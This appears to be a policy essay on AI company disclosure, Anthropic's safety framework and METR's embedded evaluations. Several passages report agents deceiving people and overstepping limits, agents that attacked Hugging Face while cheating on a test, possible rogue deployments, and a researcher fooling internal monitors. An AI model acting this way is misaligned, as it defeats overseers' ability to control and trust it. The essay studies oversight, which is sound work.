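| Forecasts for the next model | What is coming before it arrives | Anthropic, as a general warning to investors |

Anthropic has published more of these disclosures than its rivals, which fits poorly with reading Benton's essay as an attack on his former employer in particular. As a result, the public knows more about Anthropic's progress than about its rivals' and could wrongly conclude that Anthropic is moving fastest.

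The share of research that AI does has already changed some people's minds. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls the twelve-month change in Anthropic's own estimate "nothing short of a paradigm shift". The figure would be more useful with a forecast, because a company that publishes only past figures gives no warning of a sudden jump.

Regular publication would help the public understand progress at least as much as any single indicator. A company that releases a number once can choose a time when the number looks good. If it had to publish the same numbers every quarter, for every model in wide internal use, the public could treat a missing number as a warning.

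### Evidence or verdicts

Even if companies published all eight numbers, outsiders might still be unable to judge whether the numbers were right. In September, Cotra argued that companies and evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. People would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

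Cotra expects rival companies to benefit first. Their researchers rely mainly on public documents to learn how other companies train or monitor their models, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. These documents are rarely detailed enough to copy a safeguard and see whether it works. Scientists outside the industry would benefit too, and Cotra thinks they would weigh safety against speed differently, since a catastrophe could harm them but they gain much less than employees do from going faster. If evaluators had to show their evidence, people could tell which were competent and which were too friendly to the companies they inspect.

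The acceleration assessment tested this principle severely. METR told readers where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not show them what was missing, and it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public text was still useful. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public text and Anthropic's safety framework that the company had already crossed its threshold, four days before Anthropic said so. Other readers could follow her reasoning and disagree with it.

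Outside reports on AI companies don't have to be heavily redacted. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. It asked, for example, whether any of the four used designs that let a model reason in something other than English, and all four said they did not. That answer is useful to anyone who hopes to monitor AI by reading its reasoning, and it doesn't reveal any company's methods.

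But METR had to think of that question first. Under the "total research transparency" of Plan A, the most open option in the range, outsiders could examine the research themselves and find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Cotra adds that this transparency would make it much harder for a company to give its models secret loyalties, meaning a hidden disposition to serve the company's interests once governments and armies depend on them. Most of the indicators in the table require far less openness.

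### What disclosure would cost

According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but argued that the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

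This is a better argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because people who share Benton's fears should also want to avoid speeding up Anthropic's rivals. But it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a given redaction. The argument is also weaker for some information. Explaining how Anthropic removed a bottleneck in training could save a rival months, but a rival would learn almost nothing useful from hearing that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of just under 2. Anthropic let METR discuss that estimate in November, so trade secrecy is a poor reason for having left it out in August.

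Security is a stronger reason to withhold descriptions of weak safeguards, at least until the safeguards are fixed. Anthropic's August disclosure of the gap in its biological weapons filters came four months after the period it covered, when the news was of little use to an attacker. Progress indicators mostly avoid this problem, though a foreign intelligence service might use them to identify which company's models are most worth stealing.

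Published numbers could also encourage a race. In the Oxford model, rivals who learn exactly how close they are take more risks, and a shared ranking of unreleased models would give them that information every quarter. Companies could reduce the danger by publishing only their growth relative to their own past and giving absolute levels to a regulator. Some danger would remain, since a company that saw a rival's pace double might try to match it. But rivals probably already know roughly how advanced each other's models are, because researchers move between companies, as Coxon did, so secrecy keeps more from the public than from competitors.

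A delay would protect trade secrets but make the warning late. Showing the evidence to officials in confidence would avoid that delay, and British MPs are now testing whether Anthropic will agree to it. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked the company for METR's unredacted assessment. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne wanted either the full text or an explanation of each redaction by 4 December.

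Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and said the company was still assessing this trade-off. The letter gave one reason for all the redactions instead of explaining each one.

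Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the assessment in confidence by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic's reasons applied to publication, not to a committee reading it privately, and that those reasons reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The first point is difficult to answer, because Anthropic had already shown the material to METR on similar terms. Anthropic's best reply would be that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians have less experience than METR in guarding technical secrets. It could offer to let a few committee members read the text in a secure room.

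Commons committees can demand documents but have little power to punish a refusal, especially by a foreign company. The US Congress could do more. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without sharing it with OpenAI or Google.

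## Minimum standards for company safety frameworks

Even with METR's unredacted assessment, politicians would need a standard for judging Anthropic. Benton wants companies to produce safety frameworks that meet "minimum adequacy standards", but he does not say what would make a framework adequate. Anthropic's experience in 2026 helps show what would, because the company had to apply its own framework to AI that speeds up AI research, the development Benton fears most.

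### How a framework works

A safety framework has four parts. A *capability threshold* describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. A test tells the company whether a model has that ability. A safeguard is what the company promises to put in place once a model crosses the threshold, such as a filter on its answers or better protection for its weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough.

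Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains a threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- The company observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the old rate. The old rate is either the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, or the rate it would expect without AI's help, whichever is higher.
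- Automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, companies use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so their effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

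Anthropic names no fixed test for this threshold. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began arguing from the evidence available. It now says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle the question.

Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including threats from AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better ways to find *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A company at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither the most capable states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

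The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. Since April the trust has also been able to call for an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

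OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same four parts. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Twice the old pace, or models that could replace all research staff | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams |
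| Safeguard | Published plans, with stricter steps only recommended | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards exist | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

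If AI had sped up model improvement at all three companies to two and a half times the old pace, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would still be far from the fivefold pace at which it promises to halt. Google could argue either way, because its threshold uses the word "substantially" instead of a number. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

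OpenAI has since changed some of its procedures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

### METR's two reviews

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate.

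Sixteen people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said the model could not do a researcher's job, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also doubted how well anyone can answer such questions, because its earlier research had found that people's answers are poorly calibrated. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer a finer choice of answers and report evidence that would give earlier warning.

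METR also criticized Anthropic for considering whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether AI could greatly speed it up before then. This criticism has since become more important, because six months after the review, METR estimated that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic.

A model can be safe even if the safety case for it is poor, so METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject its argument without contradiction. A regulator who checked only whether anything had gone wrong would have found no fault with the February report. But a company that reaches the right conclusion from weak evidence may reach a wrong one next time and not notice.

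In its November review, METR again accepted that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. By METR's figure of 1.97, the same progress would have put the company over the threshold if the old pace had been 2% slower than Anthropic thought.

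### What followed when Anthropic crossed the threshold

Anthropic changed its account twice in about two weeks in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

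The day before that declaration, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic was right to count expected progress. By the time a benchmark shows that a model is better than expected, the research that produced it is over, so a company that waited for proof would learn of the risk late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than benchmark scores, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

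The declaration itself had few visible consequences. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Some of the planned safeguards were already under way. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists 6 October as the date it met its jailbreak-finding goal. The largest step came at the end of November, when Amodei delayed pretraining the next model until January, but the policy did not require him to.

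The policy's wording helps explain why so little had to happen. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But the company declared the threshold met without naming any model, and says its newest release has not crossed it. As the policy is written, Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a model that triggers the review.

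Anthropic's promises to delay development also cover a highly capable model that it is about to build. But they apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or strong evidence that its rivals have contained the risk. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027 and should make clear how Anthropic interprets this rule.

### What a minimum standard would have to fix

Anthropic's threshold at least contains a number, but a minimum standard would also have to specify how to calculate it and whether to resolve uncertainty in the company's favor. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

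If a company has to act only once the value is clearly above 2, it can wait until its best estimate reaches 3. If it has to act unless the value is clearly below 2, it must act when the estimate reaches about 1.33. If the estimate rises 5% a month, the second rule takes effect nearly 17 months before the first. It would also cause more false alarms, so it should trigger a milder safeguard, such as an outside review. Anthropic concedes that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

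A company must also rely on evidence that could count against it. Before the February survey, Anthropic could have stated how many of the 16 employees would have to say yes for it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. If no result would have changed its conclusion, the survey was not a test. A benchmark that every new model passes is equally uninformative, and a company should have to say so and find other evidence. Anthropic has already proposed one such measure, the share of AI research that AI does, but a company would have to decide in advance what share is too high.

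A company must make binding commitments in advance about what it will do when it crosses a threshold. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. A binding commitment can be less drastic than the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. For example, a company could have to finish its logging system before letting AI agents do more of its research, or get an outside review before its next large training run.

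Competition makes each company reluctant to bind itself in this way, which is a good argument for binding them all at once. Anthropic makes a similar point in its policy, where it says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and which cases are adequate. This is very close to what Benton demands.

Finally, a company needs limits on how it can change its own rules. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had changed it four times by July 2026. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, and the lower one covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later, and the current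 version has no entry-level threshold.

Anthropic made its latest change on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the models covered in its August report. It clarified that the threshold does not apply if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This is reasonable because the threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, and there is no evidence that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold. But with an acceleration so close to 2, even a well-meant change to the definition could alter the result.

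*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February rewrite, argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments and had said so, though readers could easily think they were binding. A critical response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how much the company benefited from people who had relied on those promises. The board can still approve a change in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect.

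A standard could let companies tighten their rules immediately but make them wait, say, 90 days before loosening them. It could also require the next risk report to include the result under the old wording, so readers could see whether the change made a difference.

### What the law requires now

No American law yet sets such a standard. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they set thresholds, assess whether their safeguards are adequate, protect their model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about following it.

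The duty to have a framework is much weaker than a duty to have an adequate one. A company could comply fully by publishing a threshold of ten times the old pace and a promise only to hold a meeting when it got there. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for declining to make one. Anthropic says it addresses California's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so the state may not be able to enforce the threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

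California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so the law's requirements for safety frameworks may not cover some of the models that advanced the frontier.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have forced courts to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, but lawmakers removed it from the version that will take effect.

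The European Union comes closest to requiring that frameworks be adequate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess, document and mitigate the most serious risks. Under the code of practice, companies must define measurable levels of risk, justify which levels they accept and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. They still write their own criteria, which the EU's AI Office can challenge. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for the largest companies is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Companies must send the full framework to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

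### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

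| Proposal | What it would add | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator that could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | The approval comes at release, when staff may have used the model for months |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

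The MONITOR Act would probably lead to an adequacy standard even if Congress did not write one, because officials who approve or reject models have to decide what is good enough. The SAFE AI Act would better address Benton's worry about what happens before release, but if it became law in April 2027, most of its measures would not start until October 2028, by which time Benton thinks there may be AI agents smarter than any human.

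Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters of these proposals would have to introduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses, but they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

### Is the science too young for standards?

The main objection to a legal standard is that nobody knows how to write a good one. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could not give precise estimates for models capable of such long tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that the problem had become worse by November. If Congress had written a benchmark into law in 2024, companies might still be running it long after it had stopped being informative. Anthropic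 has also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, and admits that its research threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

These are strong reasons not to put particular tests into law. But a standard can set requirements for the quality of a company's argument without prescribing the tests. METR noticed, without a mature science of AI, that 16 people were too few and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Regulators could require companies to state their uncertainty, say in advance what would change their minds and let a qualified outsider check their reasoning. Regulators could then update their guidance on particular tests every few months.

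American drug law developed in much this way. In 1962, only 14 years after the first modern randomised trial, Congress began to require "adequate and well-controlled investigations" showing that a new drug worked. The regulator did not define what this meant until 1970.

The comparison has limits, because researchers can count how many patients recover but cannot run a trial in which AI takes over the world. An AI regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence and would sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Without a regulator, companies make the same judgements from the same immature science, and they lose money if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to use.

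## Independent assessment from inside the companies

Benton's fourth demand is that companies let outsiders check whether they meet minimum standards. METR, which he left Anthropic to join, does this kind of work, and its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the fullest trial of the idea so far. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and called METR "an independent monitoring group", a description that is true in some senses and doubtful in others.

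Evaluators can be independent of a company in four ways. They are financially independent if the company doesn't pay them and they own none of its shares, and personally independent if they could criticise it without losing friends or the chance of a future job. They have independent access if they can see what they need without the company choosing the evidence, and independent authority if they can publish a finding, or stop something dangerous, without the company's permission. Few people have all four kinds of independence. A journalist can publish without the company's permission but may see very little, while the company's own safety team sees almost everything but can publish only what its employer allows.

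### Testing, reviewing, investigating and working inside

People often use the word "audit" for several different jobs. The simplest is testing a model by giving it tasks to find out what it can do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on such tests since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that METR could test without permission because anyone can download their weights.

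An evaluator can also review a company's report about its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the company's report can find flaws in its argument, but they will probably miss facts that the company left out.

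After an incident, investigators can use the records to work out what happened, as METR did during its six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company with access close to an employee's, and can look at training and internal use before anything goes wrong.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

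An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in May might well have seen the agents' message board. But OpenAI's own staff saw it and let the testing continue, so an evaluator who disagreed with that decision would have needed some way to act on it.

### How METR's terms have changed

While METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR later explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that these tests should not be considered audits, because it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, it lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and the companies had made no formal commitment to consider its results before release.

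By October 2025 Anthropic was showing METR both the full and the redacted versions of a report on whether its models might sabotage its work. The review by METR (2025) discussed the redactions as well as the report's argument. METR's May 2026 review of another Anthropic report relied on non-public evidence but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

The first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was a much larger experiment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

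METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March they could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

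METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack fits the trend METR warned about, although the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to keep themselves running.

None of the four companies could veto the report, but each could remove any non-public fact about itself. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the fact highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also drop out silently at any time before it approved the facts for publication, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left. METR admits that it set a high bar for objecting to redactions because it needs good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it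 tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Without such comparisons, customers and recruits can't reward the most careful company because they don't know which one it is.

| METR's work | What the company could keep out | What METR could tell readers about that |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Everything | Nothing without permission |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Non-public facts about itself | That it had removed something important |
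| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The whole review | Whether it had made redactions, if it allowed publication |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Non-public facts | Whether it had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

The October review looks like a step backwards because METR took it on under older terms. Anthropic did not use its veto and made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

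### Amodei's pledge and METR's access to Anthropic

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on every frontier company to do the same. He wanted the evaluators to check that companies keep to their safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to assess both the models and how companies train them. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR had already been working at Anthropic for a month.

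Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced the new access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. METR's team could also interview staff for the acceleration assessment.

Anthropic gives METR free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for using their models, but does not pay it. METR used most of the tokens to analyse data. Anthropic alone decides which non-public information to remove from a report. METR may then say that a company has removed something and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing material, under the approach to transparency it published in October. METR was also free to state its main conclusions about risk.

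Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test apart from the tokens. Its operational independence is less clear, because the evaluators need Anthropic's desks, computers and logins to do their work. The arrangement may be a sensible compromise, because confidential data is safer if it stays on the company's machines.

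Besides METR, Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic has also begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Accenture is a weaker choice by the financial test. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses, so a bad report about Claude could hurt its own sales.

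### What happened in the acceleration assessment

METR's report includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast its training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Agreement among the people who saw the evidence matters more when outsiders can't see it. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast. Those who disagreed may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't weigh the two views. METR says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

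According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but data on that split would best test Benton's claim that AI companies underinvest in safety. METR had employee-like access, so, like an employee, it couldn't insist on finishing an investigation after the company cancelled it.

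METR disclosed a conflict of interest as well. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

The blogger SE Gyges answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published four days after Amodei's pledge. Gyges cites METR's social ties, its small staff and its lack of any authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges thinks offering METR as a meaningful check is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

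The evidence for the first point comes from METR itself, which disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR would have to withdraw if it followed the same rules.

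METR's record at Anthropic is the best reply. In May METR criticised the company's February risk report, and in November it criticised the August one. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. (The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard.)

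METR's presence has also led to an unplanned discovery. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the records of the company's fourth break-in, which their first search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR.

If friendship biases METR, it probably biases it in Anthropic's favour. METR's criticisms, such as its complaints about Anthropic's evidence, are therefore more credible than its reassurances, such as its judgement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. For example, suppose one company report in five badly understates a danger, and evaluators never object to a sound one. If strict evaluators catch nine in ten of the bad reports, a report they approve has about a 2% chance of being bad. If friendlier evaluators catch only half, the chance is 11%.

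Gyges has a point about staffing. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about half of one person's working year. It lists 27 technical staff for all its work on every company. A lack of money may not be what keeps METR from hiring more. In late 2025, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August, it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

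METR is funded by foundations, individuals, the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Companies normally pay their own auditors, so by this measure METR is more independent than the accountants to whom Gyges compares it unfavourably.

METR has little authority over Anthropic. Anthropic can end the arrangement and rely on its other evaluators, while METR has only a handful of frontier companies to inspect. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic after Amodei's pledge, which gives METR some protection, but that protection is weakest when a finding would embarrass Anthropic more than ending the arrangement would.

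### Former employees as inspectors

METR lists Benton among its technical staff but does not describe his projects there. He was not one of the three contributors to METR's October review of what Anthropic wrote about misalignment.

Someone like Benton, who managed a team working on oversight, is more likely than an outside inspector to know which records a company keeps, which tests the staff distrust and who would know about a failure. An outsider might ask whether the company monitors its AI agents and accept the answer. METR couldn't easily learn such details from documents, but former employees usually still have a duty to keep their old employer's secrets.

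The same history creates conflicts of interest. If METR assessed Anthropic's methods for supervising AI, Benton might have to judge work that he or his friends had done. Anyone who leaves a company with shares also gains when it prospers, and Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators with such a financial interest. But Benton has also said publicly that AI companies underinvest in safety, so a company that got a bad report from him could reasonably ask whether he had already made up his mind.

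Under American securities regulations, a former employee of a company can join the firm that audits it, but must not help audit any period when they worked there. By that standard, Benton could help assess what Anthropic did after late August 2026, but he would have to stay out of the acceleration assessment because it covers progress since March 2024.

A strict version of this rule would waste much of what he knows, because his most useful knowledge is about the period he would have to avoid. METR could let him suggest questions and explain how Anthropic works, while colleagues who had never worked there gathered the evidence and wrote the conclusions. It would also have to tell readers that he had helped. METR says it discloses conflicts it can't remove, and it disclosed the job offer.

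### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the day Amodei made it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives each assessor what it needs for a particular project, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give assessors less access than employees have.

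METR's first project concerns misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run but can't choose a different run to examine.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. This limit will be difficult to enforce because damaging facts about a company's training are nearly always confidential too.

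Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but requests for confirmation also alert the company to which employee conversations are producing useful leads.

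Goodfire's role is different again, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo and METR's Ajeya Cotra disagree about what embedded evaluators should do first. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the proposed design is for a developer to make specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four:

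- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model planned it, people could detect this from the model's reasoning.

Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to test and no company's claims cover every important question. She would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

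Apollo's four claims are much better than the ones Cotra complains about, because a single well-documented case could refute the third. But evaluators who only test claims will miss whatever the company didn't think to claim. Anthropic's fourth incident turned up in records that the company had overlooked, so it was unlikely to have made a claim about them. The two approaches could work together if evaluators had enough time, which favours a permanent team over a four-month visit.

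### What legal powers would add

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors exaggerates what METR can do. Supervisors at a large American bank have a legal right to examine its records and can order it to stop an unsafe practice. The bank can't withdraw their access. Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't withhold them over a harsh finding.

METR publishes its conclusions, which makes it stronger in one respect than American bank supervision. Bank supervisors in the United States generally keep their findings secret, and a bank that published them without permission would break the law. Someone who, like Benton, wants the public to see what happens inside AI companies should be wary of copying bank supervision too closely.

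| | METR at Anthropic | American bank supervisors | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, while Anthropic supplies free tokens | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees | The EU budget |
| Can the company refuse access? | Yes | No | Only at the risk of a fine |
| Can the evaluator publish? | Yes, without what Anthropic removes | Mostly not | Yes, without trade secrets |
| Can the evaluator stop something dangerous? | No | Yes | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market |

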